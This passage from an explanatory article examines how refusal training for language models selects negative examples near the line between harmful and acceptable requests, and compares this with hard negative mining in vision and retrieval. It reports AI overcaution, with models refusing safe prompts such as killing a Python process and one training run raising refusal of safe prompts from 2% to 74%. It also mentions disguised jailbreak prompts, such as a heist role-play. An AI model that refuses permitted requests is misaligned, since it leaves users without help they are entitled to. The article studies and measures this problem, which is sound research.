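# Choosing negative examples near the boundary between harmful and acceptable responses

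## What are negative examples, and what does it mean to be near the boundary?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this stage, it will try to continue almost any prompt, including one that asks for help with a burglary. Developers then train it further on examples that teach it the behaviour they want. Some of these are negative examples, which are requests or responses that the model learns to refuse, reject or avoid.

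Blatant negative examples are easy to collect, and few people argue about their labels. Examples close to acceptable requests are harder to write and easier to mislabel, but they help show where the boundary is. It is unclear whether a model trained on these close cases learns the boundary better or just refuses more of everything near it. Researchers in computer vision and document search faced a similar problem years before anyone trained chatbots to refuse requests.

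### Where negatives enter training

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers pair each harmful prompt with a written refusal and train the model to reproduce it. At each position in the refusal, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, summed over the refusal. A less probable refusal has a higher loss, so each training step lowers the loss by slightly changing the model's weights to make the refusal more probable after that prompt.

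Developers usually mix in acceptable prompts with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined objective as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on refusals to harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to acceptable prompts)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and at α = 1 the model trains on refusals alone. The sum doesn't mark which words made a prompt harmful, so the model can also learn to refuse in response to the innocent words. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) keeps cross-entropy for harmful prompts, but on acceptable ones replaces it with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model.

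Safety datasets vary widely in size. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tune on 256 safety examples alongside 1,024 general instructions. WildJailbreak, the public training set that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, holds 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Some of its prompts are direct, and others take the form of jailbreaks, which wrap a request in role-play or a similar disguise to get past a model's refusals. Both kinds include harmful prompts and benign ones that only look harmful. Researchers also test models on its held-out portion, using the disguised harmful prompts to measure attack success rate (the share that draw a harmful answer) and the disguised benign ones to measure unnecessary refusal.

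Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a loss that behaves unusually when the two are nearly alike. The rejected response is the negative example. If the prompt asks for help with a burglary, the negative example is a response that gives instructions. If the prompt is acceptable but the model tends to refuse it, developers can use the refusal as the negative example.

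Many companies also run a separate classifier, a model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless so that the system can block the harmful ones. The classifier learns from labelled text and doesn't write refusals. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) describes one such classifier, WildGuard. Its dataset of 92,000 labelled examples covers whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether a response is a refusal.

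Large developers combine these methods. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using safety examples in fine-tuning, more safety examples in preference pairs, and a classifier called Llama Guard alongside the finished model. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) mentions classifiers that block harmful conversations, in addition to training the model to refuse. A result about negative examples for one of these methods may not apply to the others, because a classifier only has to sort text into categories, while a chatbot has to learn what to write.

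### One filing cabinet, four requests

Xue and colleagues illustrate their argument with a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents. The same cabinet can illustrate all four types of request that matter when choosing negative examples. Suppose a policy forbids help with theft and with accessing other people's property without their knowledge.

| Type | Example | Right response |
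|---|---|---|
| Blatant negative | How do I break into an office cabinet and steal the confidential papers inside? | Refuse |
| Borderline negative | My manager keeps our appraisals locked up. How can I open the cabinet and read mine without her finding out? | Refuse |
| Acceptable look-alike | I have lost the key to my own filing cabinet. How do I get past the lock? | Answer |
| Ordinary request | How should a small office organise its filing cabinet? | Answer |

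Anyone applying the policy would recognize the blatant negative as harmful. The borderline negative also counts as harmful, but it closely resembles acceptable requests. The look-alike is acceptable, even though it shares a topic and much of its wording with harmful requests.

An acceptable request can resemble a harmful one more or less closely. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful intent from the burglary request, leaving a question about how to get documents out of the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote that question at three increasing distances from the original. The most distant version didn't mention the cabinet and asked only a general question about safely obtaining office documents, which is close to an ordinary request.

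Public collections of harmful prompts may contain too many blatant ones. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety datasets rely on words with overtly negative associations, and that models that had looked reasonably safe no longer do once those words are removed.

The two middle rows of the table are a boundary pair, meaning a harmful and an acceptable request on the same subject that differ mainly in what the person asks for. López-Ávila and colleagues build their data from such pairs. These requests match more closely than requests that only share vocabulary. Kim and Kim use the example of blowing up a house and blowing up a balloon, which share a verb but not a subject, so a model could get both right from the noun. In the cabinet pair, both people want to get into a locked cabinet, and the main difference is whether they have permission.

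The dividing line within the middle rows depends on who deploys the model. López-Ávila and colleagues imagine a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same base model. Both must answer factual questions about an election, but each may need its own rule for which persuasion it will help with. An example is therefore a borderline negative only relative to a policy, and the same sentence can be a look-alike under a different one.

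In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, "borderline" examples are acceptable prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Meta uses them to measure false refusals. When Meta reports using a higher ratio of borderline examples in difficult risk areas, it means more of these acceptable prompts rather than additional harmful prompts that look almost acceptable.

### Four kinds of nearness

A policy and a trained model each have a boundary between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer, and the two rarely coincide. López-Ávila and colleagues formalise this difference. Within a topic such as politics, the policy defines a subset H of prompts to refuse, so the ideal probability of refusal is 1 inside H and 0 outside it. A real model's probability of refusal falls gradually, sometimes well outside H. Researchers who call an example "near the boundary" may mean either boundary, and they measure the distance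 in at least four ways.

Severity is the measure closest to the policy, and by this measure a request is near the boundary if the harm it could do is slight. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for harm classifiers, tests severity using the graded risk categories of the EU's AI Act. When attackers disguised harmful text that the classifiers had caught, they succeeded less often in the most severe categories, so severity and difficulty are related to some extent. But mild harm is different from contested harm. The classifiers in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a separate "Controversial" label for text that could reasonably be judged safe or unsafe depending on context or policy, and an operator can count such text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Even a request on a very serious subject can be controversial in this sense.

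Another approach is to measure how often a particular model gets a prompt wrong. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Three harm classifiers voted on every answer, and each prompt's score was the share of its answers voted harmful. The score was zero for 2,607 prompts and 100% for five. Among the 2,388 in between, the harder half began at a score of about 9%, or six harmful answers in 64. So although the prompts were written to defeat refusals, more than half never drew a harmful answer from this model, and many of the rest rarely did.

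A hard negative in this sense is one that the current model has difficulty telling from a positive, so whether an example is hard can change with the model or with another week of training. Hardness also differs slightly from uncertainty. A model is most uncertain about a prompt when half its answers are harmful, but Gupta and colleagues give the highest rank to prompts where nearly every answer is harmful.

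Resemblance in wording can be measured without a model. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 clearly unsafe prompts made by minimal edits as contrasts. For example, killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes killing a person. The safe prompts cover ten kinds of resemblance, including homonyms, figures of speech and violent words in harmless settings such as video games. The 2023 chat model Llama 2, running with its original instructions from Meta, refused safe prompts such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part.

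The remaining measure is how close prompts are in the model's internal representation. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Prompts with similar hidden states are close together. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety*, took the last layer's hidden state at the final token and compressed it to two dimensions to plot it. Harmful prompts, benign prompts and prompts that tend to provoke needless refusals formed separate clusters, with the needlessly refused ones often near the border between the other two. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that such prompts overlap with malicious ones.

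Which side of the boundary a prompt falls on can depend on where in the input the model's hidden state is measured. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction with the one at the end of the input, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Harmless prompts that the model refused tended to cluster with other harmless prompts at the earlier position and with refused prompts at the later one. The model thus represents harmfulness and refusal separately, and a prompt can be far from the boundary on one and across it on the other. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar result in GPT-OSS, a more recent open model from OpenAI. In that model, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts is nearly at right angles to the direction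 that governs refusal (cosine 0.16, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated).

These measures can give different results for the same prompt, as *OR-Bench* shows. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built it by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts into safe ones designed to trigger refusals, then keeping those judged safe by a vote of three other models. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, all intended to be near the boundary. Yet Pan and colleagues found that a significant portion of them cluster with benign prompts inside the models they examined, and that models seldom refuse these. Cui's team had already set aside a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and had included 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything.

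The opposite mismatch is just as common. A prompt might put the cabinet burglary inside a long role-play about a heist film and ask for steps that would work in a real office. Anyone who reads it through will see a blatant negative, but it looks like fiction, and a model may well answer it half the time. The prompt is hard for the model without being borderline, so an experiment that selects prompts by how often a model fails on them, as Gupta and colleagues do, does not by itself test whether negatives close to the policy's line are better training examples.

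### Over-refusal, misses and "false negatives"

A model trained to refuse can make two kinds of error. It can refuse a request that the policy allows (over-refusal) or answer a harmful one (a miss). For a classifier, a miss means passing a harmful text. Papers often report these errors in statistical terms, where the meaning of "false negative" depends on what the paper counts as positive.

In harm detection the positive class is harm, so a false negative is a miss. *Clio* uses the phrase this way when it compares Anthropic's classifiers with a separate model's rating of how concerning each conversation was: groups of conversations with high ratings and few flags are possible false negatives. Kim and Kim treat compliance as the positive class, which turns a false negative into an over-refusal. For Cui and colleagues "positive" means safe. Their three-model vote has a false negative rate of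 4%, meaning safe prompts it threw out, and a false positive rate of 16%, meaning toxic prompts it let through. (On their arithmetic, if a tenth of the rewritten prompts are toxic, about 1.8% of those that pass the vote still are.)

In document search, a model learns to place a query near relevant documents and far from irrelevant ones, which serve as its negatives. A false negative in this field is a relevant document wrongly labeled as a negative, which is an error in the training data, not a mistake by the model. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that simple methods of finding hard negatives often pick up such documents.

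"False-negative collapse" could describe a safety-trained model that begins answering harmful requests it used to refuse, or a model that deteriorates because acceptable items in its data were labelled negative. In retrieval, "collapse" also refers to representations bunching together until they lose useful information, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* recommends hard negatives as a remedy for that. Separate terms are clearer. A "mislabelled negative" is an error in the data, a "miss" is an error in behaviour, and "refusal collapse" is a sharp fall in refusal of harmful requests after training intended to strengthen it. Labelling acceptable requests as harmful in refusal training would probably increase refusal, so there is no reason to assume that mislabelled negatives cause refusal collapse.

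### Why a refusal rate needs a partner

Scoring a model on only safe prompts or only unsafe ones can make a bad model look good. A model that refuses every prompt never answers an unsafe one but, as Röttger and colleagues observe, is completely useless. A model that answers every prompt gets a perfect score on their safe prompts. The Mistral model they tested in 2023 came close to this, fully refusing under 1% of the safe prompts while complying with even the most unsafe ones.

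Recent training runs have also made models look safer by making them more likely to refuse in general. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse manipulative political requests. Refusal of those requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and the average rate of unsafe answers on three broader tests of harm fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusal of XSTest's safe prompts also rose, from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent safety of the 32 models that Cui and colleagues compared was likewise a general readiness to refuse, since the ranking by refusal of toxic prompts and the ranking by refusal of safe ones had a correlation of 0.89.

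The acceptable prompts in such a test have to resemble harmful ones, because a test that uses only ordinary requests can miss most wrongful refusals. *TRIDENT* (2025) found that general chat models wrongly refused fewer than 1% of 2,000 ordinary professional questions in each of law, finance and medicine, and dedicated harm classifiers only slightly more. Before any extra training, the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that Gupta and colleagues used refused 4.5% of plain benign prompts, but 22.4% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts written like jailbreaks.

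A judge that checks only for harm will miss unnecessary refusals. Dziri gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process. A helpful answer and a refusal that lectures the user about violence are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them. The evaluator has to label refusal separately.

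## Why can hard negatives teach more than easy ones?

The basic argument for hard negatives comes from the loss function. A harm classifier computes a raw score s for each text and converts it into a probability of harm, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). If the text is labelled harmful, the cross-entropy loss is −log p, which for two classes also goes by the name logistic loss. Each training step moves the score in proportion to the slope of the loss. Since the slope of p is p(1 − p), the slope of −log p is:

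−(1/p) × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

Training on a negative example, here a harmful text, pushes the classifier's score with a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to "harmful" (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017, *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*). A blatant negative scored 0.999 gets a weight of 0.001. A borderline negative scored 0.6 gets 0.4, as much as 400 of the blatant ones together, and a badly misjudged one scored 0.1 gets 0.9. For an acceptable text the weight is p, so a harmful-looking but acceptable text scored 0.4 also gets 0.4.

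The content of the example determines what the classifier learns from the push. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of text features, and a training step adds (1 − p) times the example's features to the weights. The blatant request from the filing cabinet example would increase the weight on "steal", which is probably high already. The request to read one's appraisals "without her finding out" would increase the weight on secrecy, which the classifier may not yet associate with harm.

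However, an example that produces a large gradient isn't necessarily useful for training. Garbled text or an acceptable request with the wrong label also produces a large error, and the formula gives it just as much weight.

### Mining hard examples for object detectors

Cross-entropy gives each easy example a small weight, but enough easy examples can still dominate training. Object detectors, which find and label things in photographs, had this problem because they classify many regions of each image, and nearly all of them are background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance at up to 100,000 background regions per object in older designs and around 70 in newer ones. Suppose a detector is 99.9% sure of 100,000 background regions and only 60% sure of another 50. The easy regions have a total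 weight of 100 and the hard ones 20, so most of the update comes from regions the detector has already learned.

In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector starting with a small random set of background images. They ran the detector on more images, added its false alarms to the training set, and trained it again. Researchers now call this hard negative mining. Felzenszwalb and colleagues later proved that, for support vector machines (a family of linear classifiers), a version of this procedure reaches the same solution as training on the full dataset.

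Shrivastava and colleagues built the selection into every training step. Their method, online hard example mining, takes two photographs and computes the loss on all of their roughly 4,000 candidate regions. Where regions overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest loss, so that one mistake doesn't count several times. It then updates the model on the 128 remaining regions with the highest loss. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, this raised mean average precision (a detection score out of 100) from 67.2 to 69.9. On COCO, a larger and harder benchmark, the score rose from 19.7 to 22.6. But training on 2,048 regions per step with no selection for difficulty reached 68.7 on PASCAL VOC, so more than half of the gain there didn't require choosing hard examples.

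The original detector already had a rule for finding difficult background regions. The rule kept only regions that overlapped an object by at least 10%, on the assumption that a partial view of an object is confusing. This is similar to choosing borderline negatives by their resemblance to acceptable requests. The rule improved a small network's score by 2.4 points and made almost no difference to a larger one. Selecting regions by the model's own loss beat the rule on both networks, by 2.4 and 2.7 points, partly because the rule excluded difficult regions that didn't touch an object.

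Focal loss keeps every example but changes the weights. Lin and colleagues multiply the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class and γ controls how strongly training concentrates on hard examples. At γ = 2, the loss on an example with p = 0.9 falls by a factor of 100, while the loss on a misclassified example falls by a factor of 4 at most. The same setting raises the ratio of the gradient at p = 0.6 to the gradient at p = 0.999 from 400 to about 54 million.

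On COCO, focal loss with γ = 2 raised average precision from 31.1 to 34.0. Raising γ to 5 lowered it to 32.2, so training can concentrate too much on hard examples. On a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0 and the best version of online hard example mining scored 32.8. Both methods favour hard examples, but mining discards the easy ones entirely, which may explain some of the difference. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to examples with large errors in case they are outliers. Focal loss is therefore risky when many labels are wrong.

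### Triplet loss and the very hardest negatives

Face recognition systems have to handle people who weren't in the training data, so they usually learn a measure of similarity instead of a fixed list of classes. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph into an embedding, which is a list of 128 numbers that marks a point on a sphere. Photographs of the same person should land close together. Each training example is a triplet with an anchor photograph, a positive (the same person) and a negative (somebody else). The loss is:

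loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive)² − d(anchor, negative)² + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. The loss is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin, measured in squared distance. Suppose the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the anchor:

| Negative | Squared distance from anchor | Loss |
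|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | 0 |
| Semi-hard | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The easy negative produces no gradient, so adding a million more like it would teach the network nothing. Under logistic loss, they would still have a small effect.

Most negatives picked at random are easy. Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*, note that random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are nearly all about √2 apart. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2022), in their review *Negative Sampling for Contrastive Representation Learning*, report that across text, images and recommendation systems, most negatives add little gradient and a few do harm. In one recommendation study they cite, choosing negatives according to the current model made training converge more than ten times faster than choosing them at random.

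Schroff and colleagues found that always using the closest negative could ruin the model early in training by collapsing every face to the same embedding. In the formula, if all the distances are zero, every triplet has a loss of exactly m, or 0.2. This is lower than the 0.4 in the bottom row of the table, so a network that trains only on triplets like that one can reduce its loss by giving every face the same embedding.

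FaceNet used semi-hard negatives instead of the hardest ones. A semi-hard negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin of 0.2. The loss on these triplets is between 0 and 0.2, and it would rise to 0.2 if the model collapsed and mapped every face to the same point. The negatives were chosen within batches of about 1,800 photographs, because searching the whole training set would have been too slow and mislabelled and badly lit faces would have dominated the results. The system reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a record at the time.

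Wu and colleagues give two more reasons why the hardest negatives cause trouble. With squared distances, the push on a negative is proportional to its distance from the anchor, so it shrinks as the negative gets closer. A negative at a distance of 0.1 gets a push of 0.2, while a positive at a distance of 1 gets a pull of 2. Logistic loss, by contrast, pushes hardest on the worst errors. The direction of the push is also unreliable when two embeddings nearly coincide, because a little noise in either one can point it in almost any direction.

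Wu and colleagues' method, distance-weighted sampling, draws negatives evenly from the whole range of distances and limits how often it uses very close ones. They tested it on photographs of products sold online, measuring how often the nearest match showed the same product. With their own loss function, random negatives gave 37.5%, semi-hard ones 61.0% and distance-weighted ones 61.7%, so most of the benefit came from no longer choosing at random. With the standard triplet loss, distance weighting improved more on semi-hard negatives, raising the result from 49.7% to 53.4%. With an older contrastive loss, it did about ten points worse than semi-hard negatives, which they attributed to not having found good settings.

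The hardest negatives can still be useful with a different loss. In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) trace the collapse to the fact that a network's weights affect many images at once. If the anchor is very close to a negative, a weight change that moves the anchor towards the positive tends to move the negative too, which they call entanglement. Their loss ignores the positive whenever the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, and only pushes the negative away.

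This made the biggest difference where hard triplets were most common. On Hotels-50K, a dataset of hotel room photographs, the share of searches with the right hotel as the top result rose from 18.8% with semi-hard negatives to 29.2%. The gain was 5.5 points on a dataset of cars and about one point or less on birds, products and clothing. So the earlier failures were at least partly due to the loss function, and do not show that the hardest negatives are useless for training.

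### When easy examples are worth keeping

These image experiments had plenty of data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found that the best examples to keep when cutting down a dataset depend on its original size. In their theory, a perceptron, which is a simple linear classifier, learns the labels that a "teacher" perceptron assigns. They train a probe model briefly and measure each example's margin, which is how far it lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary. They keep the examples with the smallest margins and train a new model on those.

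Keeping the hardest examples worked much better than keeping a random selection when there were many examples for each parameter. When there were few, it worked worse than random, and keeping the easiest examples worked better. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, and hard ones help place it precisely, which is useful only once the model has the rough position. Sorscher and colleagues then found the same reversal in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

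The method also needs a good measure of difficulty. If the probe's boundary is at an angle of 10 degrees to the true one, then with very large datasets, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Most of the difficulty measures the researchers tried on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, performed poorly, and even the best could remove only about a fifth of the data without loss. All of them also made class imbalances worse, which reduced accuracy until the researchers rebalanced the classes. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selection by difficulty scores is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

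Starting from a pretrained model may change this. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image model on a tenth of CIFAR-10, selected by difficulty, and it did as well as a model fine-tuned on the full set. Of their experiments, this is probably the closest to refusal training, which also starts from a pretrained model.

Recent theory confirms the main result and adds a condition about labels. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) analyse a linear classifier whose training labels may differ systematically from the true ones. They prove that, with abundant data and an accurate measure of difficulty, it is best to keep the hard examples if the labels are nearly perfect and the easy ones if the labels are poor. In simulations that combined small or large datasets with good or poor labels, keeping only hard examples beat using all the data only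 when the dataset was large and the labels were good.

Dohmatob and colleagues apply the theory to language models that learn mathematics. The open model Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a competition exam, when trained on 1,000 problems selected from a pool of 59,000, and 53.3% when trained on the larger pool. But on the hardest AIME questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They attribute the contrast to the base model, which they say is already strong on most of the exam but weak on its hardest part. The figures come from several papers that used different training data, so they are consistent with the theory but don't test it.

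In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) proves a more extreme version. If labels and difficulty scores are accurate and the number of examples P is far larger than the number of input dimensions N, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. With 40 dimensions and 40,000 examples, that means keeping 80, or 0.2% of the data. The error then shrinks in proportion to N/P, whereas training on everything gives the slower rate of √(N/P). When data are scarce, the best strategy is to keep a share of the easiest examples, or all examples if the difficulty scores are inaccurate.

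The slow rate applies to losses such as squared error, which penalise a correct answer for being too confident. If the target is 1 and the model's score is 5, squared error pulls the score back in proportion to the gap of 4, so easy examples distort the boundary. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in refusal training, would give the same example almost no weight. Discarding easy examples would therefore probably help less with cross-entropy than Dohmatob's proof suggests.

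### What carries over to refusal training

The gradient argument also applies to refusal training. At each position in a written refusal, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 minus the probability the model gave that token. More than half of the disguised harmful prompts that Gupta and colleagues scored never drew a harmful answer, so more training on those prompts can do little to change whether the model refuses them.

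But this loss measures how well the model reproduces a particular text, not how well it recognises harm. Suppose a model is almost certain to refuse a request, but gives the first token of the written refusal a probability of only 0.3 because it would normally phrase the refusal differently. That token gets a weight of 0.7, and the model mostly learns a new way to phrase a refusal. Selecting prompts by their loss, as detectors do with image regions, could therefore pick out prompts whose written refusals are phrased unfamiliarly instead of requests that the model misjudges. Sampling the model's answers and checking them for harm avoids this problem, though it takes more work.

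The vision results also provide little evidence about using hard negatives alone, because online hard example mining picks the regions with the highest loss whatever their class, and the pruning theories concern keeping examples close to the boundary on both sides. A simple model shows why having examples from both sides matters. Suppose requests lie on a line, with the policy's boundary at 0 and harmful requests above it. Blatant negatives are at +10, borderline negatives at +1, acceptable look-alikes at −1 and ordinary requests at −10. A logistic classifier trained for long enough will put its boundary halfway between the closest harmful and acceptable examples in its data.

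| Harmful examples | Acceptable examples | Learned boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | Ordinary | 0 | Correct, but only because both are equally far away |
| Borderline | Ordinary | −4.5 | Refuses look-alikes |
| Blatant | Look-alike | +4.5 | Answers borderline harmful requests |
| Borderline | Look-alike | 0 | Correct |

Replacing blatant negatives with borderline ones makes this classifier worse unless the acceptable examples also move closer to the boundary. The effect may be smaller in a language model, which uses far more than one dimension. Still, the vision evidence supports training on boundary pairs more than training on borderline negatives alone.

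The reliability of labels is a bigger difference. A photograph shows a particular person, so a more careful check can usually correct a wrong label. Whether a borderline request counts as harmful depends on a policy that may be vague or contested, so the most informative examples near the boundary are also likely to have the least reliable labels. The theory of Dohmatob and colleagues favours easy examples when labels are wrong in a consistent direction, as they would be if annotators followed a stricter policy than the developer intended.

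It is also unclear whether refusal data count as plentiful. In the theories, this depends on the number of examples relative to the number of parameters or input dimensions. A few hundred safety examples, as in Kim and Kim's experiments, seem extremely scarce for models with billions of parameters. However, those models had already learned much about harm and refusal from earlier training, and may only have needed to adjust a boundary they had roughly learned. The CIFAR-10 fine-tuning result is consistent with this, but its classes, such as cats and lorries, don't depend on policy decisions the way the boundary between harmful and acceptable responses does.

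The loss in supervised refusal training doesn't include distances between embeddings, so the collapse seen in face recognition can't happen in the same form. But a model that trains only on refusals can reach a low loss by refusing everything. Training on helpful answers to acceptable prompts as well discourages that shortcut, much as semi-hard negatives discourage the collapse of embeddings. Entanglement probably occurs here too. A borderline negative and its acceptable look-alike share most of their wording and often much of their internal representation, so training the model to refuse one is likely to make it refuse the other more often.

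## How does choosing hard negatives bring in mislabelled ones?

FaceNet's training data recorded who was in each photograph, so a negative was nearly always a different person. Many training sets record only what belongs together, such as a question and one passage that answers it. Developers treat everything else in the collection as negative, although some of the other passages also answer the question. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) call this sampling bias in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*. With ten equally common classes of image, a random "negative" has a 10% chance of belonging to the same class as the anchor. On CIFAR-10, they found that training on random negatives gave clearly lower accuracy than using labels to choose negatives from different classes.

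Selecting negatives by similarity raises the share of mislabelled ones. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, and 100 of them answer a certain question although nobody has labelled them as relevant. In a random draw, 1% of the negatives are mislabelled. Now suppose a search model ranks all the passages and puts 40 of those 100 in its top 200. If developers draw negatives from the top 200, 20% are mislabelled. In general:

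share among selected = share overall × (chance of selecting a relevant passage / chance of selecting any passage)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages labelled as negatives are actually relevant, and the model used for selection ranks 40 of them in its top 200. If those 200 are used as hard negatives, 20% of them are mislabelled, compared with 1% of the full pool. A better model might rank 80 of the 100 in its top 200, which would raise the share to 40%. So the problem gets worse as the selection model improves.

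These passages also have the most influence on training. Under logistic loss, the push on a negative equals the probability the model gives to its being relevant. Suppose training uses 100 negatives from the top 200, of which 80 are irrelevant and 20 are mislabelled:

| Stage of training | Probability given to irrelevant passages | Probability given to mislabelled ones | Total push on the 80 irrelevant | Total push on the 20 mislabelled |
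|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4 | 19 |

Late in training, the model is confident and correct about both groups, yet 83% of the push comes from the mislabelled passages. A random draw of 100 passages would contain one mislabelled passage, with a push of 0.95, so the total push in the wrong direction would be a twentieth as large.

### Correcting the loss without finding the errors

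Chuang and colleagues reduce this bias without identifying the mislabelled examples. They start from the standard contrastive loss, which compares an anchor with one positive and N negatives:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + N × A) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, and A is the average of exp(s) over the negatives. The loss falls when the positive gets closer to the anchor or the negatives move away. It pushes each negative away in proportion to exp(s), so the negatives most similar to the anchor get the largest push, as with logistic loss.

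If a share τ of the random "negatives" are really positives, then A mixes two averages:

A = τ × (average over positives) + (1 − τ) × (average over true negatives)

The average over true negatives is unknown, but a sample of known positives gives an estimate P of the average over positives. Rearranging gives an estimate G of the unknown term:

G = (A − τ × P) / (1 − τ)

The debiased contrastive loss uses G in place of A. For example, if τ is 0.1, A is 2 and P is 6, G is about 1.56. The loss still pushes mislabelled images away from the anchor, but subtracting P adds a pull towards known positives that offsets this on average. Sampling noise could make G negative, so Chuang and colleagues also keep G from falling below the lowest value exp(s) can take.

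They tested the loss with SimCLR, which treats two altered copies of one image, such as different crops, as a positive pair. They then trained a simple classifier on the finished embeddings. On STL10, a mostly unlabelled set of photographs, the correction raised accuracy by 4.26 percentage points. The gain was about one point on 100 classes of ImageNet, where a random negative is much less likely to share the anchor's class. With sentence embeddings, the correction improved results on four of six tasks.

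*Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that the method uses one value of τ for every anchor. But in a real collection, a common question may have thousands of unlabelled answers, while an obscure one may have none.

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, combine the correction with a preference for hard negatives. They draw an ordinary random batch and give each negative a weight:

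wᵢ = exp(β × sᵢ) / (average of exp(β × s) over the batch)

They then replace A with the average of wᵢ × exp(sᵢ), and weight the positives in P in the same way. The concentration parameter β controls how much extra weight similar negatives get. At β = 0, all the weights equal 1 and the method reduces to Chuang's. A negative with a similarity of 2 gets about 7 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0 at β = 1, and about 55 times at β = 2.

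On STL10, Robinson and colleagues compared random and hard sampling, each with and without debiasing. Hard sampling alone and debiasing alone gave similar accuracy, and both beat plain SimCLR. The combination did best, and with 510 negatives per image it scored 7.3 points above SimCLR and 3.2 points above the best result from debiasing alone. It also took only 60 passes through the data to reach the accuracy that SimCLR reached in 400. On CIFAR-10, however, the combination had little or no advantage.

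Larger values of β did not reliably improve accuracy. To find out why, Robinson and colleagues estimated P from other images of the same class, which requires labels, instead of from altered copies of the anchor. Accuracy then rose steadily with β until it levelled off. They conclude that the correction normally leaves some bias because altered copies don't represent the whole class. A high β is then harmful, they argue, because it puts the most weight where mislabelled negatives are most common. Another reason may be that their formula keeps τ at its value for a random draw. Favouring similar items raises the share of mislabelled ones, so the correction probably subtracts too little when β is high.

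Combining hard sampling with debiasing caused numerical problems on sentences, so Robinson and colleagues report sentence results only for hard sampling without debiasing. Hard sampling alone matched or beat the ordinary method on five of six tasks, mostly by small margins. The evidence that the two methods work well together therefore comes mainly from images.

### Dense retrieval and the RocketQA check

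Search has the same problem on a much larger scale. Dense passage retrieval (DPR), a 2020 system, matches questions to passages by their embeddings. Its negatives were mainly passages belonging to other questions in the same training batch, plus one or two per question that ranked highly under BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. Many of its questions had short factual answers, so its developers could filter out passages that contained the answer.

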